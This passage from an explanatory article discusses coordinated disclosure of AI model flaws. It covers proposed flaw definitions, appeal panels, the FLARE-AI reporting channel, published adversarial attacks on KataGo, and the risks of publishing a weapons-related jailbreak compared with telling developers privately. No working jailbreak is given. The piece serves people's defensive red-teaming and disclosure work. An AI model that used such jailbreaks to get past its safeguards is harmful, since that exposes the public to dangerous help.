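Cattell and colleagues propose a similar process for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure. The main difference is what counts as a flaw. A software vulnerability has to threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which would exclude many cases of bias, for instance. Under their proposal, a flaw is unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits the developer set out in the model's documentation.

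Under this definition, a developer could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral's documentation for one of its models was too sparse for the definition to work. They suggest making developers answer for any use that becomes common enough, even one they never planned.

If a developer rejects a report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. The panel would also protect developers from misleading reports. Suppose somebody submits 50 biased answers from a hiring tool, selected from 100,000 mostly ordinary ones. The developer could show the panel confidential data on all the answers, and the panel could decide whether the tool has a flaw without publishing the data.

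Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's existing process, so a researcher could reach several developers with a single report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse, which would also grade reports, pay researchers and publish figures on repair times. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and it works only if developers choose to respond.

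### What publication gives attackers and other developers

Research on KataGo shows that publishing a flaw openly can help people find and repair it when the stakes are low. The game records that Wang and colleagues published are close to an ideal report, because anyone can replay the exact moves and see where the program goes wrong. KataGo's developer could use the records to confirm the attacks and start on a repair, and other people could check whether their own Go programs had the same flaw.

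People used the same records to learn how to beat these programs by hand. That was acceptable because the only harm was lost games. Publishing a jailbreak for making weapons could help the same range of developers, but it could also help someone kill people before the slowest developer has fixed the flaw.

Keeping the jailbreak secret is also risky, because attackers may find it themselves. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and attackers have a 2% chance of discovering it each week. If the researcher is allowed to tell only one company, the other four remain vulnerable, and after six months there is a 41% chance that attackers have found it. If the researcher tells all five privately and they finish their repairs within 90 days, the chance of discovery before then is about 23%. Publishing immediately would raise it to nearly 100% while all five models were still vulnerable.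 For a dangerous flaw, telling all the affected developers privately is therefore better than telling only one or publishing immediately, as long as the developers keep the secret and act on it.

The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for sharing such information among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Developers outside the Forum might still not receive the information, which is one argument for an independent clearinghouse.

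These practices work less well for models that anyone can download, because people can keep the old version after the developer releases a repaired one, just as they can keep an old copy of KataGo. An embargo gives users time to switch to the repaired version, but the jailbreak will still work on every old copy after the embargo ends. If the old model can give dangerous help, researchers have a stronger reason to withhold the working prompt permanently and publish only that the flaw exists, which versions have it, and how to get a repaired one.
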